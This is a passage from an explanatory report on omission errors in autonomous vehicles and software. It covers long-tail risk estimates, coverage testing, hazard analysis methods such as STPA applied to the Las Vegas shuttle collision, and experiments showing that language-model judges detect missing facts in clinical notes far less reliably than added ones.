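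| | Risk in a few kinds | Risk in very many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different kinds seen | All 100, about ten times each | About 995, nearly all of them once |
| Miles between surprises after repairing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

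Engineers on the second vehicle do ten times as many repairs as those on the first but improve it by only 1%. To halve its rate of surprises, they would have to drive about 69 billion miles, which would take more than 600 years at 2 million miles a week.

Koopman calls a distribution like the second one a heavy tail, meaning that individually rare kinds together pose too much risk to ignore. In his 2018 slides, he put a question mark after the phrase when applying it to the real world. He is more confident in a later article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found that there are too many such cases to catch them all.

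If the surprises come from a mixture of the two distributions, a company that extends its early trend could expect a much safer vehicle than it will get. Suppose 50 fairly common kinds of situation cause half of the surprises and 50,000 very rare kinds cause the other half. Repairs made over the first billion miles would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to about 2.02 million. Repairs over the next billion would add only about 20,000 miles.

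Koopman, Kane and Black point out that fixing one fault may introduce another, and Waymo's school-bus fault also came with a software update. In the second column of the table, 1,000 successful repairs prevent one surprise per 100 million miles, so a single new fault that appeared that often would cancel their entire benefit.

### Sorting, general responses and severity

Koopman's argument depends on counting kinds of situation, and that count depends on how finely someone chooses to sort them. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives an extreme example. If the only categories are driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, a database covers every category almost at once. If the categories instead include enough detail about weather, clothing and paintwork, every encounter is unique, so N₁ equals n and the Good-Turing estimate is 100%.

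A sensible middle course for omission errors is to group situations that need the same response. A reversing refuse lorry and a reversing furniture van then belong together. Koopman's example of stop signs shows why appearance is not enough. A person with a hand on a stop sign may be leaning on a fixed signpost, or may be a construction worker holding up a portable sign. At the fixed sign the car may go once the way is clear, but at the portable one it must wait until the worker turns the sign round.

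Grouping situations by response also shows how a designer can avoid having to repair one kind at a time. Suppose the second vehicle gains a general response, such as slowing down early when its predictions keep changing, and this response works for 90% of the unmet kinds. The distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 10 million, even though nobody has listed those kinds. In the risk formula, the general response lowers q for thousands of kinds at once.

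Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, hope that better generalisation will have this effect. They observe that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, and they see promise in models that combine language and vision, though such models still produce false information. Koopman puts more weight on remote assistance, but a car that misreads a situation with high confidence will not request it. I. J. Good's estimate cannot help with this, because it gives the chance of meeting a new kind of situation, not the chance that the car will detect that it is new.

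Liu and Feng also dispute the emphasis on tails. They consider the shape of the distribution "not essential" and argue that the main difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events among an enormous number of possible combinations. Ordinary examples can outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the variance of the signal a network learns from grows in proportion to the rarity of the useful examples. If those examples are one in a million, the variance is at least a million times what it would be if the signal were computed from them alone.

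This is a strong point about training, because it applies even to a danger that everyone knows about, but it does not address Koopman's point about repairs. His two vehicles encounter surprises equally often, yet testing nearly perfects one and barely improves the other, so the shape of the distribution matters a great deal for repairs.

Severity complicates all of these calculations. A count of encounters gives a kind of situation that scuffs a bumper once a month 120 times the weight of a kind that kills someone once in ten years. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million Powerball tickets would probably include no prize of a million dollars or more, so an analysis of that sample would miss the prizes that matter most. A low Good-Turing estimate is therefore reassuring only if the rarest kinds are not also the worst, and there is little reason to assume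 this for vehicles.

### Measuring novelty in driving data

Hauer and colleagues tried to give engineers a rule for when to stop collecting data. They treated kinds of scenario as coupons in a collector's set and asked how many samples it takes to find every kind at least once. The known kinds come from driving data. To represent kinds missing from the data, the engineer adds one hypothetical kind and chooses its probability. A computer then draws kinds at random until it has drawn every one, and repeats this process many times.

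For a hypothetical kind with a probability of 0.001, 95% confidence required 2,991 samples with 15 known kinds and 3,001 with 45. At a probability of 0.0001, both cases required about 30,000. These figures are close to 3 divided by the probability, so the method largely reproduces the rule of three. The number of known kinds hardly matters unless some of them are as rare as the hypothetical one.

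The weakness is that somebody has to choose the probability. In one of their examples, 50,000 samples are enough to claim with 99% confidence that no kind with a probability of 0.0001 or more is missing. That claim could be true even if 1,000 kinds with a probability of 0.00001 each were missing, which together would make up 1% of encounters. Three of the four distributions in the experiments were also invented. Hauer and colleagues add that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios.

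*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the same approach to highway driving and uses a clustering algorithm to form the categories. This removes some human judgement from the sorting, but the result still depends on how the algorithm measures similarity.

Other researchers compare data with a list drawn up in advance. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) divides the number of scenario classes seen in test drives by the number in a model of the possible ones. It also lists the classes not yet seen, which helps in planning the next drive. A score of 100% would mean only that the drives had covered every class in the model, because a situation missing from the model, such as an encounter with a kangaroo, does not lower the score.

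The most direct recent evidence on tails is about driving behaviour. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one type of curve, a shifted power law, fits both ordinary driving and rare dangerous extremes, and that simulations based on it give crash rates consistent with real statistics. Extremes are much more common under a power law than under a bell curve. But a car braking unusually hard is an extreme version of a familiar situation, so this result does not establish that there are very many unfamiliar situations.

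A company could use its own logs to learn more about how many kinds of unsafe event it has yet to meet. It would fix its categories beforehand, because engineers tend to draw finer distinctions as they learn, which would make new kinds seem to appear indefinitely. Two people would then sort the events separately to check that they agree, and the company would count the new kinds in each successive stretch of driving. On Koopman's figures, a second billion miles would bring almost no new kinds if the risk were spread over 100 kinds, and about 985 if it were spread over 100,000.

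Public records are not good enough for this test. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026 and again in the autumn, which suggests that some of the risk still comes from familiar kinds of situation. However, companies and regulators are more likely to notice a problem that keeps coming back, so recalls probably overstate how much of the risk comes from recurring kinds. A thousand one-off events in different cities might never lead to a recall.

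## Hazard analysis and testing before release

A log contains only situations that a vehicle has already met, and by then a missing response may have hurt someone. Before release, developers look for gaps through testing and hazard analysis. Both methods find wrong actions more easily than missing ones.

### Why tests overlook an action that isn't there

Suppose a simple shuttle ran on the following rule. The code is invented, but it uses the stopping distance from Las Vegas.

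```
if distance_to_obstacle <= 3:
    stop()
else:
    drive()
```

A tester puts a box two metres ahead, and the shuttle stops. The tester takes the box away, and the shuttle drives. These two tests have run every line of the program. Programmers measure this with code coverage:

coverage = parts of the code that the tests ran ÷ parts of the code that exist

Coverage here is 100%. If the programmer had typed ">=" instead of "<=", the shuttle would have driven at the box in the first test, and the tester would have seen the commission error at once. But a missing horn rule is in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the coverage fraction, so coverage stays at 100% however many such rules the program lacks.

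Testing the same code more thoroughly doesn't solve this. *Code Sophistication* (2022) reports that even running every path through a program, meaning every sequence of choices it can make, might not expose a path that nobody wrote. It cites research by Hemmati in which missing conditional paths, such as an absent "if the gap is shrinking", were the largest group of faults that coverage measures left undetected. These faults may also stay hidden for longer. Among bugs that nobody reported until after the next release, 52% involved corner cases and control flow, compared with 11% of other bugs.

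High coverage doesn't even show that the tests checked what the code did. A test needs an oracle, a check that compares what the program did with what it should have done. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that tests with no oracles can still reach 100% coverage. In *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026), researchers planted faults in several programs and switched off some or all of the tests' checks. With every check off, the tests still caught between 10.0% and 59.6% of the planted faults, mainly because some faults made the tests fail with an error. With every check on, the share of places where faults escaped was 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points higher near choices that the tests ran without checking than near choices they checked.

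Better oracles would catch many of those planted faults. Researchers can also imitate an omission by deleting a line of code, but they can't do this for a horn rule that nobody wrote, and the missing rule causes no error message.

Even after a test fails, an omission is hard to trace. One common technique ranks lines of code as suspicious if they run mostly in failing tests rather than passing ones, but it can't rank a missing line, which runs in neither. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of these techniques, describes faults of omitted code as generally difficult to locate.

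### Tests that start from the requirements

Testers can avoid part of this problem by working from the requirements, the written list of what the software must do. Safety standards for cars and aircraft require such tests. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) explains that if the tests cover every case in the requirements, a feature that programmers forgot will show up as a failed test. If Navya's requirements had included sounding the horn at a reversing truck, the first test of that requirement would have revealed that the shuttle didn't do it. Without that requirement, testers working from the list would have had no reason to test the shuttle with a reversing truck.

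Hiring a second team doesn't necessarily help if both teams work from the same specification. Prokop's NASA study, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, cites an experiment in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Prokop concludes that teams seeking independence should start with different requirements and test separately.

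Trained systems have a similar weakness. Developers usually hold back some of their examples for testing, so the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples. If that collection has no photographs of revolving doors, a door classifier can score 99.9% on the test without being tested on one.

Tests for commission errors are easier to write because the tester can name the forbidden action. Security researchers found that some Google Home Mini speakers had been turning themselves on, recording thousands of minutes of their owners' audio and sending it to Google. Chanda and Banerjee suggest that developers may have built a "backdoor" for their own tests and forgotten to close it. They propose a test before release to check that the backdoor is closed. The equivalent test for the shuttle would check that it warns the driver of a reversing truck, but someone could write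 that test only after thinking of both the truck and the warning.

### How often something is missing

In a study published in 2006, João Durães and Henrique Madeira read the corrections for 668 software faults in 12 open-source programs, including the text editor Vim and the Linux kernel, and classified each fault by what the programmer had to do to the code. Something was missing in 64.2% of the faults, wrong in 33.1% and superfluous in 2.7%, according to the summary in *Field Studies on Resilience* by Durães, Fonseca and colleagues.

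| Kind of fault | Missing | Wrong | Superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a procedure | 222 | 40 | 6 |
| Checks and conditions | 113 | 53 | 1 |
| Values given to variables | 62 | 70 | 11 |
| Information passed between parts of a program | 11 | 38 | 0 |
| Larger functions needing a redesign | 21 | 20 | 0 |

Missing code accounts for most faults in steps and checks, the two kinds that most resemble an absent horn rule. But all 668 faults had escaped testing before release. If testers catch wrong code more easily than missing code, missing code will make up a larger share of the faults that remain, so the 64.2% probably overstates how often programmers' mistakes are omissions. The researchers also assumed that each program's specification was correct, so they would not have counted the absence of an unspecified feature as a fault.

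A later study of Java programs by Basso, Moraes and colleagues found nearly the same split. *An Investigation of Java Faults Operators Derived from a Field Data Study* analysed 574 faults in six applications. The most frequent types accounted for 450 of these faults, of which 280 (62%) involved something missing. The share is lower in Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java faults. The fault localisation survey reports that 30% of them relate to omitted code. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Durães and Madeira counted even a missing part of a condition as missing code.

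Studies of spacecraft software trace errors back to the requirements. In 1993 Robyn Lutz examined errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo probes, including 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each one she looked for the fault in the program, the human error that led to it, and the flaw in the development process that allowed the human error. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of her paper, about half of the safety-related faults were functions that existed but behaved incorrectly. Omitted operations were a separate group, and many of them were checks that incoming data was reasonable.

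Most of the faults in what the software did came from errors in recognising the requirements, and nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Code can therefore be wrong because a requirement was missing, and a count of missing lines of code would not include these omissions.

Lutz later repeated this kind of analysis on newer spacecraft. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) attributes 21% of the problems that engineers fixed in flight software while testing the Mars Exploration Rovers (46 of 218) to missing or incomplete requirements. An earlier version of the study, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, had found 22% (35 of 160), so the share changed little as reports accumulated. Lutz and Mikulski classified every report separately and then resolved their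 disagreements.

On seven spacecraft already in flight, 11 of 44 critical software problems led to new requirements. Four of these requirements compensated for failing or worn hardware. The other seven dealt with unusual events, such as a burst of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft and made it difficult to work out its position. These seven are the closest match to an omission error in live operation, though the sample is small.

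Prokop's study covers 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, nearly all in aerospace. For each incident, reviewers asked whether extra code could have averted it, and they answered yes for 22, or 40%. Her table gives two further results:

- In 18 of the 22, the software produced a wrong output. It stopped or fell silent in only four.
- The reviewers judged that nine of the 22 involved something the project could not reasonably have known. That leaves 13 that it could have.

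One of the 13 was the loss of a SpaceX Dragon capsule in 2015. After the rocket failed, the capsule might have avoided crashing if its software had still been able to open the parachutes. As with the shuttle's horn, the equipment was on board but the software did not use it.

The 40% figure depends heavily on hindsight, as Prokop acknowledges. The incidents she studied are also famous or well-documented failures, so the percentage does not apply to software in general. In each study, omissions are common among faults that reach users, but the definitions differ, and no single percentage can safely be applied to driverless vehicles.

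### Searching a design with guide words

A hazard analyst can work from a diagram of the system, without working code. The analyst asks a fixed set of questions about each part, including what would happen if that part did nothing.

The oldest widely used version is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which came from the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant pipe by pipe and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks how the flow might stop, what would overheat, and whether anyone would notice.

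Researchers at the University of York adapted the idea for software in a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Its analysts examine each flow of information between parts of a program. For the command that tells the shuttle's brakes to stop it, the guide words give these questions:

| Guide word | Question about the stop command |
|---|---|
| Omission | What if the command never arrives? |
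| Commission | What if it arrives when nothing is in the way? |
| Early | What if the shuttle stops long before the obstacle? |
| Late | What if it stops too close? |
| Value | What if the command asks for too little braking? |

The "late" question could have led a team to consider the shuttle's short stopping distance. None of the questions leads to the horn, because "omission" in SHARD means the loss of a message that the design includes, and a design without an automatic horn has no horn message. A team member might still suggest a horn, but the idea would come from experience of traffic, not from SHARD.

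The team can extend the search with little effort by listing every device on the vehicle that affects the outside world and marking those the software can't operate. For the Las Vegas shuttle, that list would have included the horn. If the horn had no connection to the driving software, the team would have had to decide whether it needed one.

### An STPA table for the shuttle

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from the harm and works towards the controls. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for systems in which an accident can happen although every component works. An analyst goes through four steps:

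1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process, through which actions, and with what feedback.
3. For each control action, identify when it would be unsafe.
4. Explain how each unsafe action could come about.

In the third step, the analyst asks about four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to provide an action that is needed, or provide one that causes a hazard. It may act too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the action lasts for some time, the controller may stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

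Suppose the hazard is that the shuttle is stopped or driving in the path of a moving vehicle, and the analyst gives the automation four possible actions.

| Action | Not provided | Provided | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | The shuttle runs into the truck | Sudden braking on a clear road causes a driver behind to hit the shuttle | The shuttle stops inside the space the truck needs to turn | The shuttle holds its brakes while the truck closes the gap |
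| Sound the horn | The truck driver gets no warning | The horn draws the driver's attention away from a pedestrian | The horn sounds when the truck is too close to stop | The driver takes one short beep for impatience |
| Reverse | The shuttle stays in the truck's path | The shuttle backs into a person or vehicle | The shuttle moves before checking the street behind | The shuttle stops before it is clear, or backs into a junction |
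| Alert the attendant | The attendant doesn't know that help is needed | Needless alerts teach the attendant to ignore them | The attendant has no time left to reach the controls | The alert ends before the attendant responds |

The first cell in the horn row describes what seems to have been missing in Las Vegas. If the analyst had not listed the horn as an action of the automation, the table would have three rows and 12 cells. The analyst could fill in all 12 carefully without mentioning a warning to the driver.

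The shorter table would still expose the danger, because its brake row includes the case in which the shuttle holds its brakes while the truck approaches. An engineer who reads that cell has to find a response, and might think of a horn, a longer stopping distance or a way to back up. STPA identifies the situation, but the engineer has to come up with any action that was not on the original list.

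STPA also treats people as controllers, and the Las Vegas attendant had a horn. An analyst who listed sounding it among his actions would ask why he might fail to do so, and in the fourth step might find that the handheld controller was kept in a storage compartment. That finding leads to the remedy Keolis adopted, keeping the controller available during trips. Where a mistake would have severe consequences, however, Lutz and Mikulski recommend putting a newly discovered requirement into software, because people don't always follow procedures. The row for alerting the attendant would have added little on 8 November, since he had already seen the truck.

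The source of the list of actions matters. An analyst working from SAE's 2018 list of driving subtasks would miss the horn, which California's 2026 draft includes. A list copied from the shuttle's existing software would contain only the actions its programmers had already provided.

The analyst also has to describe the circumstances in enough detail. One extension of STPA lists the relevant conditions and goes through every combination. Suppose the shuttle can be moving or stopped, the gap can be shrinking, steady or growing, and the thing ahead can be a vehicle, a pedestrian or an object:

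2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations

With four actions, each either provided or not, that makes 144 cases. One of them is "Stopped, gap shrinking, vehicle, no horn." If the analyst leaves out the change in the gap, as the shuttle's stopping rule did, only 48 cases remain, and a reversing truck falls into the same case as a car waiting at a red light. Staying silent behind the waiting car is correct, so the analyst could easily mark the whole case as safe.

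Anyone who fills in this table today knows how the collision happened, so finding the horn now is no evidence that STPA would have found it in 2017. To compare STPA fairly with HAZOP or another method, researchers would have to give the same design to several teams per method, without telling them about a known accident, and record which teams identified the missing response. Each method needs several teams because one well-informed analyst could make any method look good. Counting the hazards in each team's report would be a poor substitute, since a team can list many brake and steering faults and still miss the absent response.

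### Unknown scenarios and ISO 21448

Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without such a malfunction, such as those from a shuttle that does exactly what its makers designed it to do. Engineers usually call its subject SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality".

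The standard distinguishes two sources of these hazards. A performance insufficiency means the system can't do something well enough, for example because a camera sees poorly in low sun. An insufficiency of specification means the description of what the system should do is incomplete or unsuitable. If Navya never specified a response to a truck approaching a stopped shuttle, that would be an insufficiency of specification. In the Tempe crash, the missing goal for jaywalkers was an insufficiency of specification, and the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency.

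ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples here are for the shuttle.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A parked truck, which the shuttle stops short of | A mattress in the road, which nobody considered but the stopping rule handles |
| Hazardous | Severe weather, in which the operator doesn't run the shuttle | Apparently, a truck backing towards the stopped shuttle |

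Developers reduce the known hazardous group by changing the design or by narrowing the operational design domain. To reduce the unknown hazardous group, they must first find its members through analysis, varied simulations and long test drives. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Accident-free test drives support that argument only within the wide limits that the rule of three gives.

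This approach suits omission errors because it treats an incomplete specification as a safety problem in itself. A tester can't defend the shuttle by saying that it met its requirements. But the standard can't list the scenarios missing from a particular vehicle's specification, and its categories depend on what a company means by "known". Uber's operator trainers, for example, had prepared for jaywalkers more thoroughly than its software designers had. Lutz found a similar division on Voyager and Galileo, where safety-related faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Her recommendations include having teams track hazards together and telling developers and testers whenever a requirement changes.

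Aerospace engineers also plan for scenarios that remain unknown. NASA acknowledges in its guidance that software reflects a model of real events that nobody can fully prove or predict. It therefore requires crewed spacecraft to have a way to detect critical software faults and a manual override for the automation.

In *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) report that none of the studies they reviewed mentioned the need to address errors when setting requirements for AI. Practitioners in their survey wanted to know how to do this. Under their proposed framework, developers identify types and sources of error early and plan a response to each. In their case study, though, some requirements emerged only later because the team could not predict how the AI would respond to the available data.

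### Generating scenarios by machine

Testers can find some gaps by testing beyond the requirements. In 2007, F-22 fighter aircraft lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem. She recommends reserving some tests for unexpected situations, using randomised inputs and connecting the real sensors. She does not measure how many of her 22 cases these tests would have caught.

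Chanda and Banerjee want AI to supply the unexpected situations. They think test drives are insufficient, even long and varied ones, and they don't expect developers to think of most unusual situations themselves. Their proposal has three steps:

1. Software goes through the millions of hours of footage that traffic cameras record in hundreds of cities.
2. It picks out unusual events, looking at first for sharp changes in speed or direction, unusual use of a horn, and sudden changes in traffic flow.
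3. Developers simulate these events and use them to train driverless vehicles.

Horn use is the most promising of these signals for finding omission errors. A clip of a driver sounding the horn at a reversing truck shows both the situation and a response that a human considered suitable, so it could suggest an action missing from an analyst's list. Software would need sound, or some other sign of horn use, to find such clips.

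The other signals might have missed the Las Vegas collision, because the truck was moving very slowly and neither vehicle swerved. Software that looks for sharp movements would be more likely to detect near misses at speed. Cameras also can't show situations that arise only because a vehicle is driverless, such as a truck driver trusting it to keep its distance. Chanda and Banerjee suggest the idea for future work and don't test whether it finds situations developers had missed.

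Simulation lets developers create events that no camera has recorded. In the simplest approach, an engineer writes a template and a computer varies the numbers in it. For the Las Vegas collision, the template might include the gap between the stopped shuttle and the truck, the truck's speed, and the time before the truck driver looks round. The truck hits the shuttle if

speed × time before looking > gap

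With 10 values for each of the three quantities, the computer can run 1,000 versions and map which ones end in a collision. An optimisation program can find the dangerous combinations in fewer runs by moving towards versions in which the vehicles come closest.

Engineers can build an omission into a simulator just as they can into the vehicle. All 1,000 versions could still end safely if the engineer made the ordinary assumption that a simulated driver always brakes for a visible obstacle. The result also depends on how runs are scored. If a run fails only when the shuttle drives into something, the shuttle passes every time because it was standing still. And a simulated driver who can't hear will hit the shuttle with or without a horn, so a horn would appear useless.

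A search over numbers can't add a new kind of actor or event to the template. To find new kinds, developers can describe the shuttle's route to a language model and ask for unusual situations that might occur there. The model could easily suggest a delivery truck backing into an alley, since people have written a lot about deliveries. It may also suggest situations that can't happen, repeat familiar ones in new words, or leave out those that people rarely write about.

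Many generated scenarios, or even many simulated crashes, are therefore weak evidence that a generator has found something new. In a stronger trial, the engineers would finalize their own list first, and other people would then judge which generated failures were missing from it. The developers would reproduce those failures with the real vehicle, or with a simulator they had checked against it, and count how many led to a design change. They would also compare the generator's results with those from the same amount of extra work by people.

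Test staff can supply some of this information without a generator. Lutz and Mikulski found 26 test reports from the Mars rovers in which the software behaved as specified but surprised the tester in a way that might recur in flight. The engineers had closed all 26 without fixing anything. Lutz and Mikulski recommend treating such reports as warnings, because behaviour that surprises testers may later surprise users. A tester who reported that the shuttle stopped uncomfortably close to a truck could not have cited a violated requirement, but would have described the mismatch that later surprised the truck driver.

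## Experiments on noticing what is missing

Requirements reviews, hazard analyses and test reports all depend on somebody noticing what is missing. *Classification of Spreadsheet Errors* (Rajalingham, Chadwick and Knight, 2008) says that omissions are especially dangerous because people detect them at low rates. The paper bases this on earlier research and includes no experiment of its own.

An experimenter could test the claim by removing something from one copy of a sound document, adding an error to another, and comparing how often reviewers catch each change. Two of the studies described here planted both kinds of error, but the experiments closest to design review did not plant any.

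### Inspecting software requirements

Software teams often have several people read the requirements and search for faults before anyone writes code. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three ways of reading, using 48 graduate students in computer science. Porter and Votta (1998) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

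Participants worked in teams of three. Each person read a document alone for up to two hours, and the team then met to compile a joint list of faults. One document described a water level monitor for a steam generating system, and the other a car's cruise control. The experimenters knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second. They classed missing functions, performance limits, operating conditions or interfaces as omissions, and ambiguous, inconsistent, incorrect, superfluous or misplaced information as commissions.

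The three reading methods gave people different amounts of help:

- Ad hoc readers received the list of fault types and nothing else.
- Checklist readers also received detailed questions drawn from industrial checklists.
- Targeted readers each followed a procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

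Porter and Votta call the targeted procedures "scenarios", but they are reading instructions and have nothing to do with driving scenarios. These are the average shares of known faults that teams found, calculated from the results for each team:

| Reading method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Targeted | 51% | 38% |

The figures for professionals come from only four inspections per method, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the targeted method did best in both groups, even though its procedures addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered. The team meetings added nothing overall. Professionals found 5.0% of the faults for the first time in a meeting, but left out 6.7% that one of them had already found alone.

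These experiments don't show whether omissions are harder to find than commissions, because the reported rates combine the two. The faults were also natural ones, either already in the documents or introduced by accident when the experimenters adapted them, so the answer key held only faults that the experimenters had noticed. If they overlooked a missing requirement, it didn't count against teams that also missed it. If omissions are harder to notice, the key would contain too few of them, and the rates in the table would overstate the share of faults that teams found.

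The results suggest that a design review should give one person the job of looking for missing functions and a procedure to follow. A general checklist did not help either group. The guide words of a hazard analysis may work better, since the analyst applies each word to each part in turn.

### Language models that review clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted both kinds of error in clinical notes. Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. People can't check every draft, so companies use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to compare the note with the transcript and flag problems.

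Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the paper recommends a method that he and his colleagues designed. They released the test notes, the prompts and most of the judgements, so other researchers can check the main results.

For each consultation, the researchers listed the facts that the transcript established and corrected a note until it recorded all of them. They then made flawed copies with a single change each, which gave 500 pairs of notes. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered one in the other 202. The main analysis used 495 of the pairs and 112 clean notes. The consultations were acted or invented and involved no real patients.

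The eight judge designs came from three choices with two options each. The researchers asked the judge either to check only that the transcript supported the note, or to check for missing information as well. The judge answered either yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They ran it either once, or eight times with the answers combined.

They measured the results in two ways. Paired discrimination shows whether a judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin:

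paired discrimination = (pairs in the right order + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

For example, one design put 27% of the omission pairs in the right order and gave equal scores to 63%. Its result was 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. This measure overstates how well a judge would do in practice, where there is no clean version of the note to compare with. The researchers therefore also showed each judge the notes one at a time, and counted how many flawed notes it flagged and how many clean notes it flagged by mistake.

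Across the eight designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The bottom of the omission range is no surprise, because four designs checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and removing a fact from a note doesn't make the rest unsupported. The other four designs give a fairer comparison:

| Judge also asked about missing information | Discrimination, added or altered facts | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
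|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The gap remains large in every row. These judges would also be of little use to a hospital, because the yes-or-no versions flag almost a third of the clean notes, and the scoring versions flag flawed notes about as rarely as clean ones.

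Fox and colleagues ran these tests on a GPT-family model. When they repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, discrimination was about 0.95 for added or altered facts, compared with 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. The size of the gap varies with the model, but it appeared in both companies' models.

### Why "is anything missing?" is hard to answer

Suppose a patient says she takes 5 milligrams of a drug and the note records 50. A judge can check that figure against the transcript. If the note leaves out her allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, it has no sentence about the allergy to check. To tell whether anything is missing, the judge first has to work out everything the note should contain.

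Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes the same argument about court documents drafted by AI. A lawyer can check that a cited case exists by looking it up. But if the draft leaves out a controlling precedent, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research. Williams did not test this experimentally.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap outside medicine, on a task that looks easier. It gave 14 language models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

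A model could find every missing line by repeating the whole document, so the researchers used a measure called F1, which penalises wrong answers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of missing lines that the model listed, and precision is the share of its listed lines that were really missing. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Repeating the whole document would give a recall of 100% and a precision of about 10%, for an F1 of 18%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%.

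The researchers also tested three of the models on documents with lines inserted instead of removed. For poems, all three scored about 99% on the inserted lines, but between 30% and 74% on the removed ones. For code, they scored at least 86% on inserted lines and between 29% and 36% on removed ones. Part of the difference may be because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and must have stood out in code. This can't explain the clinical results, where the added and altered material was medical.

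Fu and colleagues suspect that these models have trouble noticing deleted lines because of how they process text. A mechanism called attention calculates how relevant each part of the input is to the next word of the answer, and a deleted line is not part of the input. When the researchers put a placeholder in each gap, performance rose by 35.7% on average. That fits their explanation, but a placeholder also shows where the gaps are, which would help any reader.

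The models in AbsenceBench are several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones. The placeholder repair is no use to someone reviewing a clinical note or a vehicle design, because they would need to know where the gap was to mark it.

### Listing the expected facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by turning the open question into many small ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

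1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists about 39 clinically important facts.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicated facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and reports whether it is there.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes with an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean ones (2.7%). A second method had one model do all the listing and checking in a single answer, with room to reason at length. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones, at about a tenth of the cost. Both methods clearly improved on the best ordinary judge, which flagged 8.3% and 6.5% respectively, but they still missed most of the notes with an omission.

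A program wrote the instructions for the second method by rewriting prompts and keeping the versions that scored better. Nobody had told it to list facts first, so the gain is less likely to depend on one team's design. However, the instructions worked well only after the researchers let the model reason more.

More reasoning also raised one ordinary judge's discrimination on omissions, from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of notes reserved for testing. Its discrimination on added and altered facts rose as well, so the gap between those errors and omissions did not close.

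Another experiment on the same set separated the effect of the list from the effect of checking each fact individually. Giving the judge the list but asking for one overall score raised discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate answer about each fact raised it to 0.786, so the list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. A single omission is hard to detect from an overall score, because one missing fact among 38 lowers the share of facts recorded by less than three percentage points.

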